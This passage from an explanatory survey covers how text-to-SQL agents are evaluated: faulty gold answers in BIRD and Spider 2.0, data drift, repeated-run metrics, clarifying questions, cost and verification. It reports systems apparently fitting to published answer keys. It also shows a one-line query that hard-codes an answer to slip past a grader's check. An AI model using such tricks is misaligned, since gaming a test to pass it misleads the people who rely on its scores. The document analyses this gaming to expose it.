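Scores on BIRD and Spider 2.0 are only a rough guide to how often a system is right, because many of the reference answers are faulty. Auditors found faults in 52.8% of the BIRD questions they examined and 62.8% of the Spider 2.0-Snow questions. When they corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions, some systems moved up or down nine places in the ranking. Some of Spider 2.0-Snow's databases have also changed or disappeared since the expected results were saved. The best systems still score above 90% on Spider 2.0-Snow, so they must match the expected result on many questions whose reference query or wording is faulty.

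### The audit

Jin and colleagues examined 498 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD's 1,534-question public development set. For Spider 2.0-Snow, they could examine only the 121 of 547 questions that have a public gold query. These 121 aren't a random sample, so the error rate among the other 426 could be higher or lower.

They worked in three steps:

1. An agent based on OpenAI's o3 ran test queries for each question and wrote a report on possible faults. It flagged 274 BIRD questions and 79 Spider questions.
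2. Two of the researchers independently checked each flagged question, and all four discussed any disagreements. They confirmed faults in 228 and 70 questions.
3. They looked for similar mistakes in other questions on the same databases. For BIRD, they also added faults that a company called Arcwise had reported earlier. The totals rose to 263 and 76.

They sorted the faults into four types, and a question can have more than one:

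| Type of fault | BIRD Mini-Dev (263 faulty) | Spider 2.0-Snow (76 faulty) |
|---|---|---|
| The gold query doesn't do what the question asks | 29% | 49% |
| The gold query doesn't fit the data or schema | 58% | 58% |
| The domain knowledge is wrong | 11% | 12% |
| The question is ambiguous | 30% | 24% |

Errors in gold queries can be large. BIRD's question 416 asks what percentage of the trading cards without a power value are available in French. The gold query joins the cards to a table of translations, so each card appears once for every language, and then divides the French rows by all the rows. It returns 13%, whereas counting each card once gives 48%. Four of the Spider gold queries also count rows more than once after a join or a FLATTEN, the same mistake agents make with nested data. Others contain the date and coordinate mistakes described earlier.

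The audit defines faults broadly. For example, the hint for several BIRD questions about patients gives age as the current year minus the year of birth. Jin and colleagues count this as a fault because the age can be a year off, but a system that follows the hint will still return the gold result. Some readers might also disagree that ambiguity is a fault. Without the ambiguous questions, at least 185 of the BIRD questions (37%) and 58 of the Spider questions (48%) would still have a fault.

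Other audits of BIRD give lower figures. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) checked 200 random questions from the development set by hand and found faults in 34%. Jin and colleagues found faults in 48% of a random sample of 100 from the same set, a difference that is probably too large to be chance. *MCI-SQL* (2026) corrected 412 questions, or 27% of the set, after a 15-day review. Auditors evidently apply different standards. Even the two *SALUS* reviewers, who used the same instructions, initially disagreed on about one question in seven. But all three studies found faults in at least a quarter of the questions they checked, while the top systems on BIRD are only a few points apart.

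### Corrected questions, different rankings

To see how much the faults affect scores, Jin and colleagues corrected 48 of the 100 questions in their random sample. They changed 41 gold queries, reworded 19 questions and fixed 17 hints, often making several changes to the same question. They then tested 16 systems from the BIRD leaderboard on both the original and corrected versions. These were all the systems that had public code and worked on the researchers' own computers.

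Twelve systems scored higher on the corrected questions and four scored lower. The changes ranged from −7% to 31% in relative terms, or from −4 to +19 points. Some of the rankings changed a great deal:

| System | Rank on original questions | Rank on corrected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
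| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

CHESS rose from 62% to 81%. It went from wrong to right on 12 questions where the researchers corrected only the gold query. In five of those, the annotators had left DISTINCT out of a COUNT, so the gold query counted some things more than once. In the shorter, earlier version of the audit, Jin and colleagues found four questions on which OpenSearch-SQL had also left out DISTINCT, so its wrong answers were marked correct.

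The new ranking isn't definitive either. With 100 questions, each is worth one percentage point, so systems with similar scores can easily change places. The ranking also depends on what the researchers correct. When they fixed only the gold queries, and not the questions or hints, the resulting ranking had a correlation of just 0.59 with the fully corrected one. The 16 systems are also old. The researchers didn't repeat the test on Spider 2.0-Snow, so it's unknown how corrections would change the ranking there.

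Zhou and colleagues estimated how large a lead has to be before it means anything. Suppose that correcting a question makes one system right and another wrong. The gap between them then changes by two questions. If this happened in a random direction on each of the 564 questions in BIRD's development set that they estimate are faulty, the standard deviation of the gap would be

σ = 2√564 / 1534 ≈ 3.1 percentage points

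A lead must exceed 1.645σ, or about 5.1 points, to be reliable at the 95% level. The top system does not lead any of the next 20 by that much.

The calculation is deliberately pessimistic, because most corrections don't affect two systems in opposite ways. In the test by Jin and colleagues, 48 of the 100 questions had been faulty, but the average system's mark changed on only about 24. However, the calculation assumes that corrections raise or lower a system's score at random, which could make the threshold too low for some pairs of systems. A system that makes the same mistakes as the annotators will tend to lose points when those mistakes are corrected, as OpenSearch-SQL did.

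BIRD's official ranking uses a hidden test set, which outsiders can't audit. Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between systems' ranks on the public and hidden sets, higher than the 0.41 their model predicts if the hidden set has no mistakes. The two sets may contain the same kinds of mistakes, which would raise a system's score on both, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model may instead overestimate the noise.

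### Repairs by the benchmarks' authors

Neither benchmark's team appears to have replied to the audit directly, but both have made corrections. The BIRD team released a cleaner development set in September 2023, which raised GPT-4's score from 46.35% to 49.15%, and another version in November 2025. According to *BIRD-SQL Dev* (2025), five PhD researchers led a review of every question, with help from engineers and master's students.

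This review missed most of the faults. Of the 68 faulty questions that Zhou and colleagues had found in their sample, 47 were unchanged in the new version. They also estimated the error rate for the whole set with a program that has four language models answer each question and looks for signs that the gold query is wrong. The program flagged 37.2% of the new version. On the hand-checked sample, it caught 86% of the faulty questions and wrongly flagged 9% of the sound ones, so the corrected estimate is

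(0.372 − 0.09) / (0.86 − 0.09) ≈ 37%

The estimate for the older version was 39%, so the review made little difference overall. Researchers who want cleaner questions can use the two corrected versions of Mini-Dev that Jin and colleagues released. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) uses them.

Lei and colleagues reworded many of the Spider 2.0-Snow questions on July 13, 2025, to make them less ambiguous, so the audit has two error rates. The earlier version of the audit used the old wording and found faults in 80 of 121 questions (66.1%). The longer version used the new wording and found faults in 76 (62.8%). Lei and colleagues had changed 71 of the 121 questions, but Jin and colleagues found that only four were now free of faults and six had gained new ones.

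One of the six is about the percentage of motorcyclists killed in collisions, with and without helmets. The new wording specifies dividing the number of deaths by the number of collisions. This isn't a percentage of motorcyclists, and it could exceed 100% if some collisions killed more than one person. But the gold query does the same calculation, so the change made the gold result easier to reach even though it made the question worse.

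On October 29, 2025, the Spider 2.0 team updated its gold queries again. The team also repaired the scoring program and updated the affected leaderboard scores. The audit used the gold queries from August 2025, so it doesn't cover these changes, and nobody seems to have repeated it since.

### When the database changes

Even when the gold query is correct, scores can be wrong because the underlying data has changed, a problem called data drift. Spider 2.0-Snow compares each answer with a saved result, but the publishers of many of its databases keep updating them. A correct query can then fail because its result reflects the newer data.

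Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* describes 32 questions on which the company's own system didn't match the expected result. The company attributes only four of them to its system:

| Cause, according to Emergence AI | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed data | 20 | A count of users rose from 465 to 467 |
| Differences between BigQuery and Snowflake | 5 | Snowflake has no equivalent of a BigQuery function for p-values |
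| Withdrawn databases | 3 | A publisher stopped sharing map data for the Netherlands |
| Wrong query | 4 | A query didn't specify how to order tied rows |

If no system could match the other 28, the highest possible score would be 519 out of 547, or 94.9%. This limit would change with the data, so the same system could score differently in February and April.

Emergence AI was judging its own system, though, and some of its explanations are doubtful. The withdrawn databases are easy to verify, and small changes in a count look like ordinary updates. But in one case a revenue figure went from 4,659 to 32,785, which could also mean that the system read the question differently. In another, a final cryptocurrency balance changed sign, and the company concedes in its notes on *Spider2-E*, its revised benchmark, that the query may have swapped addition and subtraction. On a third question, which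 counts overtakes in Formula 1 races, the expected answer is 28 and the system's was 20. The company attributes the difference to rounding.

Emergence AI removed 20 questions whose data had changed and three whose databases had been withdrawn, leaving 524 in Spider2-E. It kept five questions whose problems it attributes to differences between BigQuery and Snowflake, and added its own system's output to the accepted results for each. If nothing else changed, a system that had failed only these 28 questions and four others would now fail four of 524 and score 99.2%.

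The revision makes the scores more repeatable but does little to correct wrong gold queries. Emergence AI replaced one because it used the current date to calculate people's ages, which would all go up by one every January. It left the other gold queries in the set unchanged, so most of the faults Jin and colleagues found are probably still there.

The new scoring program also rejects some queries that contain the answer instead of calculating it. It rejects any query without a FROM clause, such as the `SELECT 60 AS total;` from the previous section, and any that pairs codes with long text values in a lookup table. A small change gets around the rule:

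```sql
SELECT 60 AS total FROM orders LIMIT 1;
```

This query names a table but uses none of its data. The check also applies only to submitted SQL, so it doesn't cover the files of results that Spider 2.0's program can also score.

### How can systems score above 90%?

QUVI's score of 94.15% means it missed 32 of the 547 questions. The audit found 76 of the questions faulty, so QUVI must have matched an expected result on at least 44 of those.

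Emergence AI's list supports the same conclusion. Jin and colleagues identify 21 of the faulty Spider questions by number in the longer version of their audit, and none is among the company's 32 mismatches. The company says it examined every mismatch but doesn't give an overall score. If it ran all 547 questions, its system matched an expected result on all 21 faulty questions, including the one whose gold query looks for weather in Ukraine instead of the Persian Gulf.

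Some faults in gold queries don't affect the result. BIRD's question about the slowest lap had a wrong gold query that returned the right driver. A gold query that leaves out the last day of a month may still rank the right city first. This probably explains many of the matches, but not the one on the weather question.

The accepted results may also include a correct answer when the public gold query is wrong. Spider 2.0's scoring program never runs the gold queries. It compares each answer with one or more saved results, and the 547 questions have 1,544 of these, or 2.8 each on average. These results don't always match the gold queries. For one question about addresses, the gold query was later revised, and its output now has a different structure from one of the accepted results. However, many of the extra results may differ only in format or in the date they were saved. The audit checked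 the questions and gold queries, so its 62.8% isn't the share of questions that lack a correct accepted result.

Claude Code's score gives some idea of how much these two explanations can account for, because nobody had adjusted the agent to the benchmark. In tests by Pham and colleagues, it scored 57.7% on Spider 2.0-Snow with only a tool for running queries. If every fault made a correct answer fail, and the 121 questions were typical, an agent that always answered correctly would score about 37%. At least 20 points of Claude Code's score would then come from faulty questions. It could have matched some of those results by making the same natural mistakes as the annotators, and its model could have seen some of the answers in training, but harmless faults and alternative results seem the simplest explanation for much of the difference.

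Later corrections could also have raised the scores. Both QUVI's score and Emergence AI's test date from 2026, after the October update. But the July update removed all faults from only four of the 121 questions, and BIRD's large review left most faults in place. The October update alone could explain scores above 90% only if it was far more thorough than either.

Developers can also adjust their systems to the published gold results. Lei and colleagues announced in December 2024 that they were releasing all of these results. Their code page describes the release as partial, but Emergence AI's count of the files suggests that it covers practically every question. A team can adjust its system without copying any answers, and there is no public evidence that any team on the leaderboard copied them. Emergence AI did find that one of its own system's queries contained the answer, as a table matching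 five codes to five cryptocurrency addresses. The agent may have taken these pairs from an earlier query.

Adjusting a system in this way can teach it the annotators' habits, including bad ones such as removing quotation marks without saying so, mentioned earlier. At the time of the audit, seven questions required this removal. All seven are among the 21 that Emergence AI's system seems to have matched, so either the October update fixed their scoring or the system had somehow learned to remove the marks. Kim and colleagues warned that developers can also write expected answers into a semantic layer.

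Harmless faults and alternative results probably explain how an ordinary agent can score well above 37%. They are less likely to fully explain a score of 94%, because a system scoring that high must also match results that depend on an unusual reading of the question or an unstated rule. Some fitting to the answer key seems likely, though good business definitions could explain part of the rise.

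Researchers could settle much of this by writing a correct query for each of the 76 faulty questions and running it through Spider 2.0's scoring program, but nobody appears to have published such a test. If most of the correct queries passed, the faults would matter little for the scores, but if most failed, the top systems would be getting credit for wrong answers.

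## What do tests with dialogue, repeated runs and costs reveal?

A score from a single run shows how many questions an agent got right that time. It doesn't show whether the agent would get them right again, whether it would ask about an unclear question, or how much a correct answer costs. On the same questions, one agent scores 55% or 79% depending on how researchers count its attempts. Agents lose most of their accuracy on ambiguous questions by answering without asking for clarification. On one company's benchmark, the reported cost of a correct answer ranges from $0.57 to $15.35.

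### Counting repeated attempts

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can answer the same question differently on two days, as QUVI did in the tests described earlier. Researchers who run an agent k times on each question can summarise the results in several ways:

- **pass@1** is the share of questions that a single attempt gets right.
- **pass@k** is the share on which at least one of k attempts is right.
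- **majority@k** is the share on which the most common of k answers is right.
- **All-k success** is the share on which every one of the k attempts is right.

If an agent has a probability p of answering a question correctly, and its attempts are independent, then

P(at least one right) = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

P(all right) = p<sup>k</sup>

An agent with a 70% chance of being right on each of eight independent runs is almost certain to be right at least once, but has only a 6% chance of being right all eight times.

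Pham and colleagues report the first three measures for FlexSQL and two other agents on Spider 2.0-Snow, all with the model gpt-oss-120b:

| Agent | pass@1 | majority@8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexSQL | 55.15% | 59.74% | 78.68% |
| DSR-SQL | 33.27% | 50.37% | 63.24% |
| ReFoRCE | 44.12% | 48.90% | 62.32% |

FlexSQL answered 300 of the test's 544 questions correctly in one attempt and 325 by majority vote among eight candidates. At least one candidate was correct on 428 questions, so on 103 of them the vote selected a wrong answer when a correct one was available.

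Someone with an answer key could pick out those 103 answers. A user has no key and sees only the answer that the agent returns, so pass@8 describes what a perfect method of choosing among the candidates would achieve. The relevant figure for a user is 59.74%, or 55.15% if the agent makes only one attempt. Doubling the number of candidates to 16 raised the accuracy of FlexSQL's majority vote to 65.44%, a gain of 31 questions.

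The choice of measure can also change which system looks better. ReFoRCE beats DSR-SQL by 11 points on single attempts but trails it by 1.5 points after a vote. On Spider 2.0's SQLite questions, FlexSQL's single attempts are 7 points less accurate with gpt-oss-20b than with the much larger gpt-oss-120b, but its pass@8 is 78.52% with both.

Pham and colleagues don't report all-k success, but their numbers set a rough upper limit. Let a be the share of questions that FlexSQL got right all eight times. It is largest if every other question that FlexSQL ever solved had only one right attempt. If the single attempt was typical of the eight,

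a + (0.7868 − a) / 8 = 0.5515

which gives a ≈ 0.52. The true share could be much lower.

### Random errors and steady ones

Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model gives inconsistent answers to the same question or consistently fails particular questions. Eizaguirre and colleagues ran each of a small set of BIRD questions 50 times with each model. On one question, GPT-4o was right in 52% of runs, so a single test of that question was practically a coin toss. GPT-5.2 was right in only 4% of runs on the same question, but in every run on several others.

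Running a question several times can expose GPT-4o's uncertainty because its answers disagree. GPT-5.2 needs a different remedy because it would almost always repeat its mistake. A majority vote would then choose the wrong answer, and a user who ran the question three times as a check would probably become more confident in it.

Errors also add up when a report relies on several queries. Suppose the shop's monthly report has ten figures, each from its own query, and each query has a 90% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the whole report is right only 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.35), just as for a query that needs ten tables and columns. If several errors come from one misunderstanding, such as what "sales" means, fewer reports contain mistakes, but those that do contain more of them.

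### Eleven ambiguities in one question

Some disagreement between attempts comes from ambiguity in the question. Emergence AI counted 10 to 12 ambiguities in the average Spider 2.0-Snow question and sorted them into nine categories. The most common was a concept that matched several tables or columns. Unclear dates and vague words such as "recent" were also very common.

Emergence AI's example uses Google Analytics data. The question is how many days passed between the first visit and first transaction of each visitor who made a transaction in February 2017. The company finds 11 ambiguities in this question, including which date field to use, whether to read times in the website's time zone or in UTC, and what counts as a transaction or a visit. It is also unclear whether "first" means first ever or first in February.

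In an invented example, a visitor first came to the site on January 20 and made a purchase on January 25. The visitor returned on February 3 and made another purchase late in the evening of February 10, when it was already February 11 in UTC.

| Reading | Days |
|---|---|
| First visit ever to first purchase ever | 5 |
| First visit ever to first purchase in February | 21 |
| First visit in February to first purchase in February | 7 |
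| The same, with dates in UTC | 8 |

Each reading corresponds to a query that runs without an error. As with the shop's March total, the data can't show which reading the person asking has in mind.

The count of 10 to 12 ambiguities uses a broad definition that includes column names and sort order, which many users wouldn't care about, and Emergence AI doesn't explain in detail how it counted. In the audit by Jin and colleagues, only about 18 of 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions were ambiguous enough to count as faulty. Even so, three or four ambiguities that affect the answer to a question give an agent many chances to return a number the user didn't want.

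### Agents that can ask

In *BIRD-INTERACT*, Huo, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents can resolve such ambiguities by asking questions. Their benchmark, which appeared at ICLR 2026, has a full set of 600 tasks and a "lite" set of 300 with simpler databases. Twelve annotators took clear LiveSQLBench tasks and made them ambiguous by replacing precise conditions with vague phrases such as "elderly people", leaving out details such as the number of decimals, and removing entries from the documentation. In one case, they deleted the definition of AVS, a score that the documentation used to define "urgent care". Tasks in the full set have 3.9 ambiguities on average.

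A language model plays the user. Simulated users can make a test too easy by giving away the gold query, so this one works in two steps. It first decides whether the agent's question concerns a planned ambiguity, concerns another reasonable detail, or should be refused. It then answers using only the relevant part of the gold query. When Huo and colleagues asked simulated users questions they should have refused, ordinary ones responded inappropriately up to 67.4% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the best version of the new design. They also had human experts play the user on 100 tasks with seven models. The models' success rates with the humans correlated at 0.84 with their rates under the new design and at 0.61 with their rates under an ordinary simulated user.

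After the agent solves the first question, the user asks a follow-up that may depend on it. The test has two settings. In the conversation setting, the agent may ask as many questions as there are ambiguities, plus three, and may correct each query once. In the agent setting, it decides for itself when to read documentation, run queries or ask, and each action uses up part of a budget. The results for three of the seven models on the full set are:

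| Model | Conversation: first question | Conversation: both | Agent: first question | Agent: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.50% | 8.67% | 29.17% | 17.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.00% | 16.33% | 20.33% | 10.33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.33% | 14.17% | 27.83% | 12.67% |

GPT-5 ranked first of the seven models as an agent but last in conversation. To find out why, Huo and colleagues gave it the clarifying conversations that two other models had held with the simulated user, and asked it to write only the final query. Its success rate rose significantly, which means much of its trouble in conversation came from the questions it asked.

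Analytical questions were much harder than tasks that change a database. As an agent, GPT-5 solved 58.42% of the first questions that involved changes but only 15.61% of the analytical ones. No model solved more than 19% of the analytical questions in either setting. These models are now more than a year old. Huo and colleagues ran each model only once to save money, so small differences in the table mean little. *Learning to Retrieve* (2026), a study of memory for SQL agents, reports the mean and standard deviation of five runs on this benchmark.

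### Do newer models ask enough?

In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 171 of the 300 tasks in the lite set, choosing only tasks the model could solve when given all the clarifications in advance. Its failures should therefore come mostly from how it handles ambiguity. It solved 22.8% of these tasks without asking questions and 74.3% when it could ask freely.

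This is a large gain, but the 74.3% isn't comparable with the scores in the table because of how Li and colleagues chose the tasks. The same model also played the user, which may have made the conversations easier than they would be with a person.

Many of the right answers involved luck. On average, each task had 3.6 annotated ambiguities and the agent asked 2.3 questions. It asked about every ambiguity and then returned the right result in only 33.9% of the tasks. In another 40.4%, it returned the right result but left at least one ambiguity unresolved, so the same behaviour would have given a wrong answer to a user who meant something slightly different.

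Raising the agent's target from two questions to ten increased accuracy from 64.9% to 88.9%. But with a target of ten, it asked 2.9 questions per task about unimportant details and 1.8 that the user couldn't answer. Li and colleagues also found that the agent often planned a useful question and then dropped it after a few replies. They built PlanPool, which keeps a list of planned questions and blocks the final query until the agent has asked or deliberately deleted each one. With PlanPool, accuracy rose to 81.3%, with 4.2 questions per task. On a selection from the full set, PlanPool covered more of the ambiguities but was no more accurate than the ordinary agent, at 67.1%.

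Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *ABISS*, found a similar pattern with ten models on questions written by language models for BIRD's and Spider 1.0's databases. Each ambiguous question has two simulated users who mean different things by it. When researchers told the models what kind of ambiguity a question had, average accuracy on the ambiguous BIRD-based questions was:

| Condition | Accuracy |
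|---|---|
| The model must answer at once | 20.3% |
| The model can ask | 64.6% |
| The model knows the intended meaning from the start | 72.4% |

After a relevant reply from the user, the models wrote SQL that was nearly as accurate as when they had known from the start what the user meant. Most of the remaining loss in accuracy came from conversations where they didn't ask for clarification. When they had to identify the type of question themselves, they mistook about half of the ambiguous questions for clear ones, and accuracy fell to 53.7%. Claude Haiku 5.5 asked for clarification in only 3% of the conversations where it had made this mistake. When given the correct label for the same questions, it asked in 59.6%.

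The results also help explain why a majority vote can settle on a reading the user didn't mean. On questions where at least five models each favoured one reading when they answered without asking, 94% of those models favoured the same one. These databases are much smaller than a company's warehouse, and experts judged only 83.1% of a sample of the gold queries to be correct, so the scores are approximate.

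An agent doesn't have to ask about every ambiguity, because many make no difference to the answer. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) describes a system that runs a query for each reading and asks about a choice only if changing that choice alone changes the result. For example, if no one orders from the shop around midnight at the end of the month, the monthly total is the same in UTC and Toronto time, and the agent can skip the question. Liang and colleagues point out that a single corrected record can make two readings give different results. A saved query that returned the right total when the agent wrote it may then start returning the wrong one.

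### Discovering what a customer needs

A company that wants its own text-to-SQL system must first decide things such as which SQL dialect the system needs and how fast it must answer. In *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (November 2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested whether agents can do this work. A forward-deployed engineer joins a customer's team, finds out what it needs and builds it. The Oracle study is based on a real four-month project in which one engineer delivered a text-to-SQL model to another team.

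The researchers wrote down 17 requirements from that project and six decisions the customer had left open. Gemini 2.5 Pro played the customer and began with an incomplete request. The agent could ask questions, request files and inspect them before submitting a list of requirements. Liu and colleagues ran each of 15 models ten times at each of three levels of vagueness.

Across all runs, the agents correctly recorded 60% of the requirements that the opening request left out. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 81.7%, while the open-weight models averaged between 42% and 49%. A more detailed opening request didn't consistently help. More rounds of questions didn't always help either, since Opus 5.5 did as well with 5.5 rounds as Opus 5 did with 9.0.

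The agents also lost information they already had. The customer disclosed 4,122 facts in these conversations, and 874 of them (21%) never reached the agents' final documents. An average gives every omission the same weight, however important it is. In one run, Grok 4.7 recorded 82% of the requirements but left out the limit on response time, which the finished system had to meet.

Results again varied widely between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 60.6% on average from the moderately vague request, with a standard deviation of 29.8 points, so one good run would not have reliably predicted the next. The scores are also rough because a language model assigned them, and it agreed with human reviewers on only 70.6% of the labels they checked for recorded requirements.

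In the second part, four models received the requirements and had to train and deliver a small model that writes Oracle SQL. The small model had to score at least 60% on Spider 1.0, produce at most ten queries that failed to compile on 100 real questions, and nearly always respond within 15 seconds. Each of the four models tried two ways of working, and two of the eight attempts met all three targets. The attempt with the highest score on BIRD missed the target for real questions because 13 of its queries failed to compile. The human engineer's system met all three targets, with six queries that failed to compile.

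One of the two successes came from GPT-6.1 Sol. That model was run three times with each of two ways of working, and only three of the six runs finished the training and one met every target. Even a successful attempt doesn't guarantee right answers for the customer, because the check on real questions covered only whether the SQL compiled, so a query that compiled but returned wrong results would have passed.

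### Speed, cost and the size of the data

Repeated attempts and clarifying questions cost money, and on very large data the queries themselves can cost more than the model. Eizaguirre and colleagues use the term "Text-to-Big SQL" for this setting and propose three measures. The first, VES*, gives each question a score of

correct × (needed columns / returned columns) × (gold query's time / agent's total time)

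and averages the scores. An answer counts as correct if it contains the gold result. Suppose the gold query takes 10 seconds, and the agent takes 20 seconds in total and returns the right column plus an unnecessary one. Its score is 1 × ½ × ½ = 0.25. The second measure, VCES, also divides each score by the cost in dollars.

The third is the expected cost per valid query. If an attempt costs C and is valid with probability p, a user who retries until one succeeds needs 1/p attempts on average, so

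CVQ = C / p

Eizaguirre and colleagues compared ten models on eight BIRD questions that most of them answered well. Accuracy barely distinguished the best models, but speed and cost did:

| Model | Accuracy | Seconds per question | Cost per valid query |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 6.6 | $0.011 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 8.4 | $0.004 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 12.6 | $0.036 |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 79.6 | $0.013 |

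For every model, the slowest step was having a language model check the draft query, which took 42% to 72% of the total time.

On TPC-H, a standard test for analytical databases, one query took 13.3 times as long when the researchers increased the data a hundredfold, to about a terabyte. The agent's own work took most of the time on small data, but running the query took most of it on large data. A single run at the largest size cost about $1. At that price, an agent that is right 90% of the time costs $1.11 per valid query, and one that is right half the time costs $2.

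The formula assumes that users can tell when to stop retrying. Because a silent error looks like success, many users would accept the first wrong answer and pay for only one attempt. The formula also assumes that each retry has an independent chance of success. On the BIRD question that GPT-5.2 almost always got wrong, a valid query cost about $0.20, compared with a cent or less on questions that it reliably got right, and most of that $0.20 would be spent repeating the same mistake.

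### DevRev's cost per correct answer

Varadharajan and colleagues calculated a similar figure for the four agents on their DevRev benchmark. They divided the amount spent on GPT-5.2 by the number of correct answers. The cost per question in this table follows from their figures:

| Agent | Correct | Time per question | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DevRev team's system | 91.7% | 161 s | $0.52 | $0.57 |
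| ReFoRCE | 29.1% | 74 s | $0.27 | $0.93 |
| APEX-SQL | 27.2% | 200 s | $1.25 | $4.60 |
| FlexSQL | 37.1% | 1,653 s | $5.69 | $15.35 |

ReFoRCE cost the least per question, but fewer than a third of its answers were right. FlexSQL wrote four plans for each question and used about 1.2 million tokens, 11 times as many as the DevRev team's system.

As explained earlier, the scoring rules may have been unfair to the other agents. But FlexSQL would still be expensive if every answer had been marked correct, at $5.69 per correct answer. The comparison between ReFoRCE and the DevRev team's system is less certain, because ReFoRCE's accuracy rose to 63.2% with the planning hints described earlier. If its cost per question stayed the same, a correct answer would cost about $0.43, less than with the DevRev team's system.

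These figures leave out the cost of finding wrong answers. Suppose an analyst spends $10 worth of time checking each answer and catches every mistake. At the accuracies in the table, a correct answer then costs about $11 with the DevRev team's system and $35 with ReFoRCE. Once checking is included, the model's price hardly matters, and the more accurate agent is much cheaper.

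## Can a wrong query be caught without an answer key?

When someone asks a company's database a new question, there is no known correct result to compare the answer with, so the agent, a second model or the user has to judge the query itself. Automatic checks catch many wrong queries. In one test on small databases, they flagged 64% of a strong system's errors. They are much weaker when every attempt contains the same mistake or when a column doesn't mean what its name suggests.

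### Translating the query back, or running it on invented data

*Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) treats checking a query as a separate task from writing one. A verifier accepts or rejects a finished query based on the question and the schema, without access to a gold query or the company's data. The verifier is a fresh model session without the reasoning that led to the query, because a model often misses flaws in its own reasoning.

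The first method, round-trip critique, has two steps:

1. A model translates the SQL back into ordinary language.
2. A model compares the translation with the original question and decides whether they ask for the same thing.

The shop query that returned 160 instead of 50 flattened the product lists before adding up revenue. A literal translation of it would be "for every product in every session, add that session's revenue, and count the products". The owner asked for total revenue, which should include each session's revenue once, so comparing the translation with the question reveals the mistake. A looser translation, "the total revenue and number of products across all sessions", would match the question and hide the mistake.

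The second method, synthetic execution, resembles the unit tests that programmers write:

1. A model invents a small database that fits the schema.
2. It works out from the question what the answer should be on that data.
3. The verifier compares this answer with the result of the query on the same data.

For the shop, the invented table might have two sessions:

| session | revenue | products |
|---|---|---|
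| X | 100 | [Boots, Socks] |
| Y | 30 | [] |

The right answer is a revenue of 130 and two products. The query returns 200 and 2, so the verifier rejects it. If both invented sessions had exactly one product, the query would pass. The model can also misread the question or add the numbers wrongly in step 2, and the verifier may then reject a correct query.

The DevRev system's check for repeated rows, mentioned earlier, is designed to catch mistakes like the shop's. Varadharajan and colleagues also have a model look at the first few rows after the query runs. It rejects only clear contradictions, such as hundreds of rows in answer to "how many tickets", so it would probably accept a revenue of 160.

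### What a 64% catch rate is worth

Alrashed and colleagues used questions from Spider 1.0, BIRD and KaggleDBQA, a smaller benchmark with databases from the data-sharing site Kaggle. Their methods flagged 64% of a state-of-the-art system's errors, more than standard error detectors did.

The value of this depends on the false alarms, since a verifier that rejected 64% of all queries at random would also catch 64% of the errors. Suppose an agent answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. The verifier catches 192 of the wrong answers and lets 108 through. The rest depends on how many right answers it rejects:

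| Right answers rejected | Answers shown | Wrong among those shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 808 | 13% |
| 10% | 738 | 15% |
| 40% | 528 | 20% |
| 64% | 360 | 30% |

Alrashed and colleagues also used their verifiers to audit the benchmarks and found that flawed benchmark labels caused over two-thirds of the system's apparent failures. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, report a similar gap. GPT-5.1's results matched the gold result on 69% of Spider 1.0 questions, but a language model that graded the answers more flexibly accepted 93%, excluding a few unclear cases. Some of the mismatches were only differences in format, such as 0.83 instead of 83%.

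If agents' real error rate is lower than their scored error rate, more of a verifier's rejections will be false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a verifier that rejects 64% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones would reject 32 wrong answers and 95 right ones.

None of the three benchmarks has company-scale or nested schemas, so the 64% may not hold for a data warehouse, where both methods probably work less well. If an agent uses an outdated copy of the orders table, the translation of its query can read exactly the same as the right query's. To invent data for a nested VARIANT column, a model that sees only the schema has to guess the fields inside, and it may make the same wrong guess as the agent.

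Invented data also lacks the oddities of real data. In an illustrative example from Venkat and Anjali, someone asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. The query counts the rows whose location column names the state and returns 2. The correct answer is 213. The query misses most of the sites because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago and now records the state in the site identifier. An invented table would most likely have a location in every row, so testing the query on it would not reveal the error.

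### Declining to answer

A system that doubts its answer can decline to give one. Researchers describe the result with two numbers:

coverage = questions answered / questions asked

selective risk = wrong answers / questions answered

Suppose the shop's owner asks 100 questions and the agent would get 70 right if it answered them all. It declines 30, of which it would have got 20 wrong and 10 right, so its coverage is 70%. Of the 70 answers it gives, 10 are wrong. Declining therefore lowers the selective risk from 30% to 14%, but the owner loses 10 correct answers.

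How often an agent should decline depends on the harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs *c* points and declining earns nothing, then answering with a probability *p* of being right earns

p − c(1 − p)

on average. This is positive only if *p* is greater than c / (1 + c). When a wrong answer costs one point, the agent should answer if it is more than 50% sure. When it costs ten, the agent needs to be more than 91% sure. *TrustSQL* (2024), a benchmark that subtracts points for wrong answers, found that most advanced methods did well without penalties but that high scores under severe penalties were very hard to reach.

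Declining to answer is a poor response to a question that has two good answers. Xu and colleagues note that Snowflake's Cortex Analyst rejects questions that its classifier marks as ambiguous. Checks for wrong SQL don't help with such questions either, because the query is correct under one reading. Their method first decides whether a question is ambiguous and, if it is, answers each reading separately. On ambiguous questions, it answered every reading 29 to 63 percentage points more often than a system that gives a single answer.

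### Stopping at the choice of tables

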